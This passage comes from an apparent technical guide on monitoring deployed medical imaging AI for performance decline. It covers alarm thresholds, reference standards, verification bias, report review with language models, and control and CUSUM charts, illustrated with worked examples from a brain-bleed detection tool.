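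When cases are plentiful, the quicker test can detect declines that may be too small to matter. The hospital has 950 scans without a bleed each month, enough to detect a fall in specificity from 94% to 92%, or 19 more false flags a month. Clinicians have to decide whether that increase matters, because statistical significance doesn't measure clinical importance.

### False alarms and delay

A tighter limit detects a fall sooner but produces more false alarms. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends minimizing the detection delay while keeping false alarms below a rate chosen in advance.

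FDA scientists have measured this trade-off in simulations. Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, in *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points*, simulated a daily performance figure that dropped from 0.86 to 0.83. They tracked it with a control chart that adds up successive departures from the baseline, and tried several settings:

| Setting | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
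|---|---|---|
| Low alarm limit, counts small departures | 26 days | 404 days |
| Higher alarm limit, counts small departures | 37 days | 1,251 days |
| Low alarm limit, ignores small departures | 184 days | 8,197 days |

Raising the alarm limit cut false alarms to a third and delayed detection by only 11 days. With small departures ignored, a hospital would see one false alarm every 22 years, but detection would take five months longer. For a tool that looks for urgent conditions, the raised alarm limit seems the best of the three settings.

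With the first setting, the example hospital would take more than two years, not 26 days, to detect a three-point fall in sensitivity. The simulated figure varied by chance about as much as a sensitivity calculated from 50 bleeds, and the hospital takes a month to see that many.

Measures that use every scan give much faster results. *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026) tracked the share of mammograms that a tool left unflagged, which requires no reference standard. This method detected a shift of 1.5 standard deviations within five days on average, with 293 days between false alarms. A hospital can therefore set a tight limit on the flag rate and review it daily or weekly, but allow more time to assess sensitivity.

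Hospitals can calculate the chart settings with AIM-CU, a statistical tool presented by Prathapan. It takes an acceptable false alarm rate and returns the settings and the expected delay.

### Two limits and a minimum sample

Different responses need different limits, because an unnecessary investigation takes a few hours of staff time, while an unnecessary suspension takes away a tool that is helping patients. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices* recommends matching limits to graded responses and justifying each limit by the tool's intended use and the harm an error could cause.

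The example hospital might review its tool after every 100 bleeds, or about every two months. It could investigate if the tool had missed 16 or more and suspend it if the tool had missed 20 or more. The chance of each response at a single review would be:

| True sensitivity | 16 or more misses (investigate) | 20 or more misses (suspend) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4% | 0.2% |
| 85% | 43% | 11% |
| 80% | 87% | 54% |
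| 70% | Over 99% | 99% |

If the tool's sensitivity stayed at 90%, the hospital would investigate needlessly about once in four years and almost never suspend the tool by mistake. If sensitivity fell to 80%, the hospital would very probably investigate at the first review, and would suspend the tool about half the time. One review could easily miss a fall to 85%, but the hospital would have another chance to notice it two months later.

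The right limit for suspending a tool depends on what would happen without it. A triage tool with 80% sensitivity still brings forward 40 of the hospital's 50 monthly bleeds, and switching it off would return all 40 to the ordinary queue. Suspension makes more sense if staff have come to treat an unflagged scan as safe, or if they have another way to prioritise urgent scans.

A limit also needs a minimum number of cases. Suppose the hospital investigates whenever measured sensitivity drops below 85%. If the true figure is still 90%, the chance of a false alarm is 41% with 5 bleeds, 12% with 50 and 4% with 100. A practice with five bleeds a month would investigate a sound tool almost every other month, because a single miss lowers its measured sensitivity to 80%.

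It is therefore better to schedule sensitivity reviews by the number of bleeds than by the calendar. Checks on the images themselves also need a large enough sample, because *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* found that the ability to detect drift depended heavily on sample size. A minimum sample should not stop staff from looking into an individual miss, or from acting at once if the tool starts to flag half of all scans.

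### Limits for subgroups

A good average can hide poor results in one group of patients, but every extra check brings another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the example hospital divides its patients into five age bands for each sex, and tests both sensitivity and specificity in each of the ten groups. That makes 20 independent checks. If each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is:

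1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

The hospital would probably get an alarm at every review even if the tool worked equally well for everyone.

It could divide the 5% among the 20 checks, so that each had a 0.25% chance of a false alarm. The overall chance would return to about 5%, but detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in one group would take about 139 bleeds instead of 69. At five bleeds a month in each group, collecting that many would take more than two years.

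Dolin and colleagues point to methods that control the expected share of alarms that are false, rather than the chance of any false alarm. These methods usually detect more real falls in performance, but staff must accept that some alarms will be false.

Wider limits can also reduce false alarms. *KAISEN (2026)* simulated subgroup monitoring for models that predict the risk of 16 diseases, with a shift added partway through each of 48 runs. Doubling the alarm limit from four standard deviations to eight cut false alarms from 59 to 11, while detected shifts fell only from 41 to 38. These models were not imaging tools, and a smaller shift might have been much easier to miss with the wider limit.

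No method makes up for a lack of cases, so the example hospital should set formal limits for only two or three groups, chosen in advance. If another group's figures look poor, staff can examine the scans without treating the result as proof of a fault.

### Should regulators fix common limits?

The main argument for common limits is that hospitals and suppliers have reasons to be lenient. A department that has paid for a tool may not want to find that the tool has failed, and a supplier that sets its own limit can choose one it expects to meet. The FDA raised a similar objection to Harrison.ai's petition. A common limit would also help small practices without a statistician and give patients the same minimum protection everywhere. UK breast screening provides a precedent, limiting a service's recall rate to 9%.

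The same tool can have a different sensitivity at two hospitals because their patients differ. The stroke tool that found 69% of blockages in one study would have found about 79% if more of the blockages had been in the larger artery. Under a national minimum of 75%, the tool would fail with the first mix of patients and pass with the second. The choice of reference standard can matter even more, as it did for Google's mammography system in London.

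Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, argue for local standards and propose that each hospital keep a profile of how a tool performs on its own scanners and patients, much as hospitals keep local records of which antibiotics work. They add that a tool's usefulness depends partly on how many false positives a department can tolerate. An emergency department with a radiologist on site all night may cope with far more false positives than a department that has to phone a radiologist at home.

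A fixed minimum can also leave a serious decline undetected. If the minimum sensitivity were 85%, a tool that fell from 97% to 86% would still pass, although its miss rate would have more than quadrupled.

RAPS reports that US industry groups consider existing controls sufficient. But the American Hospital Association sees gaps in how regulators monitor devices in use and wants monitoring to be proportionate to risk, according to the trade magazine 24x7. That could mean stricter checks for a bleed detector than for a tool that measures breast density, rather than a single threshold for both.

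A registry such as Assess-AI allows a hospital to set a limit relative to results at other hospitals instead of a fixed one. Comparing similar hospitals removes some of the unfairness caused by differences between patients. But participation in Assess-AI appears too low so far to provide a dependable benchmark for most products, and a relative limit would miss a decline that affected every hospital at once.

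The case against a single tolerance threshold for all imaging AI is strong. Common thresholds are more realistic for one narrow use at a time, such as breast screening, where programmes already share definitions and follow women for years. For other tools, regulators could standardise the method by requiring manufacturers to publish their thresholds, along with the reference standard and minimum sample size behind them. Hospitals could then see when a manufacturer's threshold was too lenient, and set stricter ones where their patients or staffing required it.

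## Establishing when the tool was wrong

To measure sensitivity, a hospital has to count the tool's mistakes, but routine care seldom reveals them. A patient whose head CT looks normal usually goes home without another test to confirm there was no bleed. The evidence that does arrive may be late, cover only some patients, or come from a radiologist who had already seen the tool's result. A hospital can still get a usable estimate if it chooses carefully which scans to check and corrects for the ones it leaves out.

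### Comparing the reference standards

| Reference standard | Usual delay | Cost to the hospital | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology | Days to weeks | Low if a doctor has already ordered the test | Exists mostly for patients in whom someone suspected disease |
| Later scans and outcomes | Hours to months | Staff time to search records | Disease may have appeared or cleared up in between |
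| Cancer registry | Months to years | Data agreements and record linkage | Includes some cancers that began after the scan |
| Expert re-reading | Days | Minutes of specialist time per scan | Experts cannot see what the image does not show |
| Radiologist's report | Hours | Almost nothing | Misses some disease and may repeat the tool's mistakes |

Pathology is the strongest evidence for cancer, but doctors don't use biopsies to confirm brain bleeds. Registries help identify cancers that screening missed, but researchers often don't use them. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found that only 7 of 13 studies linked women with negative screens to a registry.

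Expert re-reading is the usual substitute, but experts can miss disease too. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviewed 44 studies of AI that detects inflammation at the root of a tooth. In 33 of them, the AI was judged against a person's reading of the same image. But in one study of human jaws that the review cites, readers of a single digital X-ray found only 27% of the disease visible under a microscope. An AI tool that matched those readers perfectly would score 100% against their readings and still miss nearly three-quarters of the disease. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, avoided this problem by using CT to check a chest X-ray tool, though a hospital can do that only for patients who had both scans.

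The radiologist's report is the cheapest standard and the only one that exists for nearly every scan. In *Real world validation of an AI-based CT hemorrhage detection tool*, general radiologists' reports had 88% sensitivity and 98% specificity for brain bleeds against an expert consensus. Reports may be less reliable for other conditions. *Evaluation of the clinical performance of an AI-based application* puts their sensitivity for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays at 70%, though this is based on very few cases. A second reader helps, but in the Stockholm comparison, Järlevi and colleagues still found 8 bleeds, out of 176, that both radiologists had missed and at least one tool had flagged.

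Staff also have to agree on what counts as a miss. At a trauma centre in Melbourne, Aidoc's tool flagged 20 of 2,916 head CTs whose reports described no bleed, according to *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software for intracranial haemorrhage*. Nine of the 20 did show a bleed, but two of those bleeds were already described in a separate report and three others were normal findings after surgery. The radiologists therefore missed nine bleeds if all of these count, or four if those five are excluded.

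### Reports that copy the tool

A report is weaker evidence about a tool if the radiologist saw the tool's result first. The flag may make the radiologist search harder, or it may become part of the reason for the diagnosis. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls the second problem incorporation bias and warns that it inflates sensitivity and specificity.

AI suggestions can strongly influence radiologists' readings. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were deliberately wrong for 12 of the mammograms. On those, very experienced readers gave the correct rating 45.5% of the time, compared with 82.3% when the suggestion was right. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 19.8% and 79.7%. The AI was simulated and wrong unusually often, so the effect in practice may well be smaller.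 *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* also found that AI false positives influenced radiologists, but it did not test whether radiologists overlook what a tool fails to flag.

Suppose the example hospital's radiologists accept 10 of the bleed tool's 57 false flags in a month and, because there was no flag, overlook 3 of the 5 bleeds it misses. Their reports describe 57 bleeds, 10 of which do not exist, and the tool flagged 55 of the 57. Measured against the reports, its sensitivity is 96% and its positive predictive value is 54%, whereas the true figures are 90% and 44%.

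The same habit can hide a decline in sensitivity. If the tool starts to miss 10 bleeds a month and the radiologists overlook 6 of them, the tool will appear from the reports to have caught 50 of 54 bleeds, or 93%, although its real sensitivity has dropped to 80%.

Reports written during a silent trial are free of this bias. Once the tool is live, the hospital needs evidence that doesn't depend on it, such as a later scan or a second radiologist who sees neither the flag nor the original report. In *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists*, two senior radiologists separately judged each disagreement between AI and report without knowing who had written the report, and a third settled disputes. However, they knew what the AI had flagged. Mixing in some unflagged scans would have made the review less prone to bias.

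### Why flagged scans are not enough

Checking only the flagged scans takes less work, since the example hospital has just 102 of them a month. This gives a good estimate of positive predictive value (45 of 102) but no information about sensitivity, because every missed bleed is among the other 898 scans.

A small random check of those 898 does not help much either. They contain 5 bleeds, so a sample of 100 would include 0.56 bleeds on average. There is a 55% chance that it includes none, which would give an estimated sensitivity of 100% when the true figure is 90%. If it includes one, that bleed represents about nine in the whole group, and the estimate is 83%.

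Hospitals create a similar problem whenever they follow up positive results more often than negative ones, which is called partial verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives an invented example of 500 people screened for cancer:

| | Abnormal image | Normal image |
|---|---|---|
| People screened | 100 | 400 |
| Had a biopsy | 75 | 40 |
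| Cancer confirmed | 50 | 5 |

Counting only people who had a biopsy gives a sensitivity of 91% (50 of 55). The standard correction, named after Begg and Greenes, uses the cancer rate among verified people to estimate the number of cancers among the rest, as *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains. That gives:

- abnormal images: 100 × 50/75 ≈ 67 cancers;
- normal images: 400 × 5/40 = 50 cancers;
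- sensitivity: 67 ÷ (67 + 50) ≈ 57%.

The correction assumes that people who had a biopsy were typical of everyone with the same imaging result. If doctors biopsied people with normal images because those patients had felt a lump, the estimate of 50 is too high and the true sensitivity is better than 57%. The result also depends on a few cases: with 2 cancers among the 40 biopsies instead of 5, corrected sensitivity would be 77%. As that paper's title suggests, these corrections work badly when there are few false negatives, as is normal for a good tool.

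### Choosing which scans to review

A hospital can do much better by using the radiologists' reports to decide where to look. Suppose the example hospital's reports miss 3 of the 45 bleeds the tool flags and 1 of the 5 it doesn't, and never describe a bleed that isn't there. One month then looks like this:

| | Report describes a bleed | Report describes no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the scan | 42 scans, all with a bleed | 60 scans, 3 with a bleed |
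| Tool does not flag it | 4 scans, all with a bleed | 894 scans, 1 with a bleed |

An expert reviews all 64 disagreements and finds 7 bleeds. If the hospital assumes that the tool and the report are right wherever they agree, it counts 45 flagged bleeds and 4 missed ones, which gives a sensitivity of 92%. *Deep learning algorithm in detecting intracranial hemorrhages on emergency computed tomographies* used this approach for 4,946 head CTs. Review of 162 disagreements confirmed 62 bleeds, and the estimated miss rates were 10.9% for the radiologists and 12.4% for the AI. Both rates would be higher if there were bleeds that the radiologists and the AI both missed.

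To find out how many bleeds escape both, the hospital also needs a random sample of the agreements. It gives each bleed in the sample a weight equal to the size of the group divided by the number of scans reviewed:

Sensitivity = true flags ÷ (true flags + misses found among disagreements + weight × misses found in the sample)

Over a year, the example hospital would have 540 true flags, 48 missed bleeds among the scans where the tool and the report disagreed, and 12 more among the 10,728 scans that both called normal. If it reviewed 100 of those 10,728 scans a month, it would most likely find between zero and four of the 12 bleeds, each with a weight of about 9, and would estimate the tool's sensitivity at between 87% and 92%. If it ignored the reports and instead drew 1,200 scans a year from everything the tool left unflagged, the estimate could easily range from 83% to 97%.

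At five minutes a scan, reviewing the extra sample takes about eight hours a month, on top of about five for the disagreements. A hospital that can't spare that time could review fewer agreements and accept a wider range. The sample should also include some scans that were positive in both the tool's output and the report, because if a radiologist copied a false flag into the report, that scan will be among them.

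Sampling is more efficient if it favours scans that are more likely to have been misread. Suppose 94 of the 894 agreed normals scored just below the operating point. Staff might review 50 of those and 50 of the other 800. A bleed found in the first group would count as about 2 and one in the second as 16, so a single bleed in the second group could still distort a month's estimate. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) tested a method that both divides cases into groups and samples more of those where errors are likely. The combined method generally needed fewer expert labels than either technique alone, though some weaknesses remained in extreme cases.

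If the supplier doesn't provide scores, the hospital could prioritize agreements when the results of several independent models cast doubt on them, using the method Fang, Johnston and colleagues describe in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025).

A simple random sample of all scans needs no weights. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) used one, drawn from the scans that 44 UK hospitals had sent to a teleradiology company. However, experts must review many scans for such a sample to include enough bleeds.

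Random review becomes essential if AI reports some scans alone, because there is no human report to compare with the AI's for those scans. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists should report a random selection of the X-rays that the AI has called normal.

### Using language models to read the reports

Finding the disagreements requires knowing each report's conclusions. A large language model can extract them, as one does for the Assess-AI registry. It can work from the impression alone, which is the report's short summary of its conclusions.

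*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) used nine language models to assess a Viz.ai bleed detector on 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals. Two radiologists read 1,726 of the report impressions, mostly from cases where the tool and the models disagreed. They could not classify 236 (14%) because the wording was ambiguous or was only a phrase such as "no change". Among the rest, the best model recognised 85% of the impressions that described a bleed. These were hard cases, so the figure for ordinary reports should be higher.

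Several models often wrongly counted swelling or blood on the scalp as bleeding inside the skull, because the instructions had not explained the difference clearly enough. A majority vote can't correct an error that most of the models share.

The choice of language model also changed the tool's apparent performance. Flanders and colleagues scored agreement between the tool and the reports on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. For the same tool and scans, the score was 0.52 when GPT-4o read the reports and 0.57 when all nine models voted. A hospital that replaces its language model should therefore run both the old and new models on the same reports for a while.

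Results can be hard to compare over time, as two studies from Emory University show. Dapamede, Khosravi and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond FDA Clearance*, used a small Llama model to read reports from 2023 and found that a commercial tool for detecting bleeds had 92.2% sensitivity and 90.3% specificity. Chavoshi, Mansuri and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Performance Evaluation of a Commercial Deep Learning Model for Intracranial Hemorrhage*, used GPT-4o and found 81.5% sensitivity and 97.4% specificity. Both papers compare the tool's performance with the same FDA figures, so it is probably the same product.

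Measured sensitivity was ten points lower in the second study, but that study used a different language model and left out uncertain cases and bleeds after surgery. A higher operating point could also explain why specificity rose as sensitivity fell. The mix of bleeds matters too, because the tool found 86.8% of acute bleeds and 66.8% of chronic ones. I would not call the difference degradation without running the same method on both sets of scans.

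When disease is rare, small error rates in the language model can greatly distort the tool's measured sensitivity. On 100 test reports, GPT-4o had 96% sensitivity and 97% specificity. At the example hospital, a model that performed this well would correctly label 48 of the 50 bleeds but also wrongly label about 29 other reports as bleeds. The tool would have flagged about 45 of those 77 cases, so its sensitivity would appear to be 58% instead of 90%. GPT-4o must have done better across all of Emory's reports, because otherwise the tool could not have scored 81.5%.

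The remedy is to have someone review the disagreements, which would include nearly all of the 29 false labels. The reviewer could dismiss most of those in seconds.

### The study of 332,809 head CTs

The largest of these studies is the one from 37 US practices that linked Aidoc's false positives to the make of scanner. Rohren and colleagues used ChatGPT-4 Turbo to read the reports. Aidoc's tool had flagged 13,569 of the 332,809 scans (4.1%), and radiologists reviewed 200 of those flagged scans, chosen at random. Carey, in *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring*, gives a breakdown from which one can work out the approximate numbers:

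| What the review found | Scans |
|---|---|
| Tool and report both identified a bleed | 120 |
| Tool identified a bleed that the report missed | 7 |
| Report described a bleed but ChatGPT misread it | 1 |
| Tool raised a false flag | 72 |

ChatGPT labelled 120 of the 200 reports positive and 80 negative. Its only error was a negative label on a report that described a bleed. The imaging tool's positive predictive value was about 64% (95% confidence interval roughly 57% to 70%). With the tool's help, the radiologists had a sensitivity of 93.6% and a specificity of 100%.

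Those percentages apply only to flagged scans. Nobody reviewed any of the 319,240 scans that the tool didn't flag, so the study can't show the tool's sensitivity. If 64% of all flags were right, the tool found about 8,700 bleeds. With 90% sensitivity, it would have missed about 970, or one in 330 unflagged scans. With 70% sensitivity, it would have missed about 3,700, or one in 86. The results are consistent with either figure. The results also don't show the radiologists' overall sensitivity, because the sample left out every bleed that the tool missed.

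ChatGPT's high score may not hold for the unflagged scans either. It made no false positives on 79 negative reports, but its true false positive rate could still be almost 4%. Even a rate of 1% would wrongly identify bleeds in about 3,200 of the unflagged scans.

The study is also too small to measure drift. Its 200 scans over six months come to about 33 a month, which gives each month's positive predictive value a margin of error of plus or minus 16 percentage points. Rohren and colleagues did establish that a language model can read this kind of report well enough to replace most of the manual work. A good next step would have been to run the same model on a few thousand unflagged reports and check the ones it called positive.

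### The Royal College's pneumothorax audit

The Royal College of Radiologists describes a simple and an in-depth audit for a tool that detects a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) on chest X-rays. In the simple one, staff review every X-ray the tool flagged over a set period and calculate positive predictive value. They also check the emergency department's notes from before the radiologist's report to see whether the doctors there had already recognised the condition.

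For the in-depth version, software searches all the reports for mentions of pneumothorax, ignoring phrases such as "no pneumothorax", and matches them with the tool's results. Experts then settle the disagreements. Suppose a hospital does this for 2,000 X-rays during a silent trial:

| Tool | Report | X-rays | Pneumothorax after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 32 | 32, accepted without review |
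| Positive | Negative | 38 | 6 |
| Negative | Positive | 8 | 7 |
| Negative | Negative | 1,922 | 0, accepted without review |

The tool found 38 of 45 confirmed cases, a sensitivity of 84%. Its positive predictive value was 54% (38 of 70), its specificity was 98% (1,923 of 1,955), and its enhanced detection rate was 13% (6 of 45).

The College's definitions leave some room for error because they count a flag as false if the report doesn't confirm it, although the protocol also includes an expert review to establish the truth. A hospital that skipped that review and used the reports alone would calculate a sensitivity of 80% and a positive predictive value of 46%. It would also count as mistakes the six cases in which the tool had been most useful.

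The larger gap is in the bottom row. If the tool and the reports had both missed 5 cases there, sensitivity would be 76% instead of 84%. Adding a random sample of those 1,922 X-rays would make the audit much stronger.

The College suggests repeating the audit once the tool is live. It accepts that staff who only want to detect change may not need to establish the truth in every case, provided they use the same method each time. This approach can detect a broken data feed or a jump in false flags. It is less reliable for comparing the silent trial with live use, because radiologists can see the tool's results in live use and may start to agree with it more often. The enhanced detection rate will also tend to fall after the tool goes live, because radiologists act on the cases it finds.

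### Tools that draft whole reports

All these methods assume that the tool answers yes or no, but some newer tools draft the entire report for a radiologist to correct. The FDA gave Aidoc's First Read, which drafts chest X-ray reports, a breakthrough designation in June, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). In November, Harrison.ai announced the same designation for its own drafting tool in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). The designation gives a company closer contact with the FDA during development but does not permit it to sell the tool.

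A draft report can contain several errors at once. It might correctly identify a bleed but put it on the wrong side, leave out a fracture and mention a previous scan that never took place. A program that checked only for bleeding would mark this draft correct. A hospital has to decide which errors matter, and putting a bleed on the wrong side matters far more than clumsy wording.

Counting the radiologist's corrections is the easiest measure. AuntMinnie's *Radiology Partners, Mosaic acquire Cognita Imaging* reports the companies' figure that 87% to 98% of Cognita's AI-generated results needed at most one clinically significant edit. This figure is hard to interpret because that one edit could be correcting a missed bleed. Counting edits also misses errors that the radiologist didn't notice, and the radiologist is more likely to copy the AI's errors when the final report starts as the AI's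 own text.

Blinded review deals with part of that problem. Aidoc had independent specialists assess more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases without knowing which reports had used First Read, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). This measures how well radiologists perform with the tool. To see whether the drafts themselves are getting worse, a hospital would also need to save the AI's original drafts and compare a random sample with reports by radiologists who had not seen them.

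The FDA is paying for a way to do this on a larger scale. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes an 18-month contract, announced in September and effective from 22 June. Several language models will grade human and AI reports together. The approach builds on GREEN, an open-source method for finding clinically important differences between an AI report and a radiologist's. Radiologists will examine the most serious disagreements and decide, for example, whether the drafting model made a mistake or the language models graded it badly. Cognita plans to apply the method to about 1 million examinations, whereas studies with human readers usually cover a few hundred. That should be enough to compare results across scanner makers, care settings and rare diseases.

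The language models in a jury can still all make the same mistake, as with the scalp injuries that Flanders and colleagues describe. A bleed missing from both the draft and the radiologist's report will also go undetected unless someone looks at the images again. Cognita develops report-drafting models, so outside researchers should test the method before hospitals rely on it to judge Cognita's products or its competitors'.

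## Detecting a change in performance

A hospital can count a tool's results every day at almost no cost, and the counts will quickly show a broken data feed or a sharp rise in false positives. They are much less useful for detecting missed disease. A hospital usually has to compare the tool's results with radiologists' reports or confirmed diagnoses to notice that it has begun to miss bleeds, for example. The table lists the main signals, starting with the cheapest.

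| Signal | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Failed or missing analyses | Broken data feeds, scans the tool cannot process | Wrong results |
| Processing time | Overloaded servers, unusually large scans | Wrong results that arrive on time |
| Flag rate | Large rises in false flags | Most falls in sensitivity |
| Score distribution | Shifts too small to change many flags | Whether the scores are right |
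| Image metadata | New scanners, software and scan settings | Updates to the tool, and whether a change matters |
| Disagreements and overrides | Extra misses and false flags | Errors that radiologists share or copy |
| Measured accuracy | Degradation itself | Small falls, until enough cases accumulate |

### Missing and slow results

At Mayo Clinic, the two signals that are easiest to collect have caught several faults. The weekly count for a tool that maps nerve pathways on MRI fell to zero because someone changed the description attached to the scans, so the routing software no longer recognised them. Another tool's count also fell to zero, which Cook and colleagues traced to a change in the hospital's technical systems. They retired that tool because an alternative was already in use elsewhere. Before formal monitoring began in 2024, radiologists often had to tell the team that results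 were missing.

Partial failures are harder to spot. A Mayo tool that outlines arteries in the head and neck failed increasingly often during 2024, but the running average stayed below 5% and each failure seemed isolated. At the annual review, the team compared failures by scanner and found that many came from new photon-counting CT machines, whose very large images and thin slices the tool could not handle. It often ran for over an hour on such a scan before failing, while specialists took a median of 44 minutes to outline the arteries without it. A monthly failure rate for each scanner, or a limit on processing time, would probably have revealed the pattern sooner.

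These tools were Mayo's own, and none of the faults made a tool less accurate on the scans it completed. A hospital with a commercial product may need the supplier's logs to do the same checks. The Royal College of Radiologists advises hospitals to make sure suppliers report processing times and failure rates. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stanford Health Care also monitors whether its systems are working, separately from their accuracy and their effect on care.

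### A control chart for the flag rate

A control chart plots a figure over time between two limits that chance alone would rarely cross. Chow and colleagues note that the method comes from industrial manufacturing. The example hospital expects 102 flags from 1,000 scans a month, and the standard deviation is:

√(1,000 × 0.102 × 0.898) ≈ 9.6

Limits three standard deviations either side of 102 are about 73 and 131. If nothing changes, the count will cross one of them about once in 30 years. The chart responds very differently to different faults:

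| What changes | Expected flags a month | Chance of an alarm in one month |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 102 | 0.3% |
| Specificity falls from 94% to 90% | 140 | About 80% |
| Sensitivity falls from 90% to 70% | 92 | About 2% |
| Bleeds fall from 50 to 20 a month, tool unchanged | 77 | About 34% |
| The tool misses every bleed | 57 | About 99% |

The number of flags depends mainly on the 950 scans without a bleed. A four-point fall in specificity adds 38 flags, whereas a 20-point fall in sensitivity removes only 10. Sensitivity would have to drop to about 32% before the expected count reached the lower limit. A sound tool in a quiet month is far more likely to trigger the alarm than a tool that misses three in ten bleeds.

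Separate charts for each scanner are worth the small extra effort. If three scanners share the work equally, each should produce about 34 flags a month, with an upper limit of about 50. If a software upgrade raised one scanner's count to 55, the hospital's total would rise to only 123, which is within the overall limits, but that scanner's count would exceed its own limit.

The mammography upgrade in Grampian is the best test of this signal on a real decline in performance, although researchers plotted the recall rates years later. A live chart would very likely have shown the jump in the first month.

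### Finding small, lasting changes

An ordinary control chart judges each month alone, so a tool can produce slightly too many flags for years without crossing a limit. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart adds the monthly excesses together. For a rise in flags, the calculation is:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this month's flags − expected flags − allowance)

The allowance, usually half a standard deviation, stops ordinary variation from building up. When the total passes a set limit, often five standard deviations, the chart raises an alarm. A second total tracks falls in the same way.

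At the example hospital, the allowance would be about 5 flags and the limit about 48. If specificity fell from 94% to 93%, the tool would flag about 112 scans a month instead of 102. Each month would add about 5 (112 − 102 − 5) to the CUSUM total, which would pass 48 in the tenth month. The ordinary chart would take 44 months on average to detect the same change and would raise slightly more false alarms.

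The fall in sensitivity to 70% lowers the count by 10, so the second total would also take about ten months to reveal it. By then the tool would have missed about 100 more bleeds than it should have. Measuring sensitivity directly on confirmed bleeds would work much better. According to the sample size formula used to set tolerance thresholds, about 20 confirmed bleeds, or less than two weeks' worth, would usually be enough to detect so large a fall.

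CUSUM charts can also adjust for changes in the mix of patients. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues predicted how often each of two commercial chest X-ray tools should report a finding, based on the patients' age and sex, and charted departures from that prediction. The charts signalled a change in four findings. For example, one tool reported a mass in the centre of the chest more often, and the other reported calcified arteries less often.

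Nobody knows whether these four alarms were correct. Each chart had a 5% chance of a false alarm by design, so 80 charts would produce about four by chance. Neither supplier updated its tool during the study, and age and sex capture only some of the differences between patients. The trial therefore showed that hospitals can run such charts on commercial tools, but not that the charts detect degradation. Some of the researchers worked for the company that makes the monitoring platform.

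The platform kept raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the team extracted the second trust's data too late to analyse its images or the tools' outputs. A hospital that needs ten months of counts to detect a small change should check how long its platform keeps them.

### Scores and image metadata

A tool's scores can change before its flag rate does. If the example hospital's tool starts giving scores of about 0.6 to bleeds that used to score 0.9, it will still flag them all at an operating point of 0.40, so the flag rate won't change. But another shift of the same size could push many bleeds below the operating point. Comparing this month's scores with those from a baseline period would reveal the first shift.

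One common method, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the share of scans below each score in the two sets and finds the largest gap. If that gap is too large to be due to chance, the distribution of scores has changed. The cause could be a change in the patients, so the result is a reason to investigate but doesn't measure accuracy.

Many hospitals can't use this method because they never receive the scores. The FDA-cleared bleed detector that Fang and colleagues studied returns only a yes-or-no result and the slices it flags as suspicious.

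Image metadata, the technical details stored with each scan, are easier to get. At Mayo, Cook and colleagues receive an alert when a scanner model appears for the first time or when a numerical setting falls outside its previous range. In Grampian, a similar alert for new software versions could have flagged the first mammogram from an upgraded machine, before there were enough cases to calculate a recall rate.

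Most new scanners and settings will not harm the AI tool's performance, so staff who treated every metadata alert as a fault would soon tire of them. The alerts are more useful for deciding when to look closely at the flag rate and for explaining a jump in it. They don't detect a bad update to the tool itself, because the update doesn't change the images.

### Disagreements and overrides

Counting disagreements between the tool and the radiologists' reports is the easiest way to look for missed disease, but the total can hide a drop in sensitivity. If every report at the example hospital is correct, an ordinary month has 62 disagreements (57 false flags and 5 missed bleeds). When sensitivity falls to 70%, the total rises only to 72, below its three-standard-deviation limit of about 85, but missed bleeds rise from 5 to 15, above their own limit of about 12. A hospital should therefore chart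 the two kinds of disagreement separately.

This works less well if radiologists rely on the tool. If they overlook three in five of the bleeds it misses, the number of bleeds found only in the reports rises from 2 to 6, which is just inside the limits.

A high agreement rate does not guarantee good sensitivity. Respiratory Therapy describes a study of more than 32,000 CT scans in which a pulmonary embolism tool agreed with radiologists 97.8% of the time but missed 15% of confirmed cases.

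A summary on the website of Aidoc, which sells such tools, gives the most detailed figures on how fast disagreements reveal a change. A language model read the reports of 11,999 CT scans for pulmonary embolism from April 2023 to June 2024, and radiologists reviewed the 373 cases (3.1%) where it disagreed with a commercial detection tool. The monitoring system signalled drift when the disagreement rate stayed above its 95% confidence interval for seven days in a row.

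A fall of 2–3% in specificity doubled or tripled the disagreements and was detectable in about three weeks. The fall was presumably simulated, although the summary does not describe how it arose. The summary's totals suggest a smaller effect on total disagreements. About 10,700 scans showed no embolism, so a fall of two to three percentage points would add 214 to 321 false flags over the whole period, raising the 373 disagreements by 57% to 86%. The 111 scans that the tool flagged and the report did not would increase to roughly three to four times that number.

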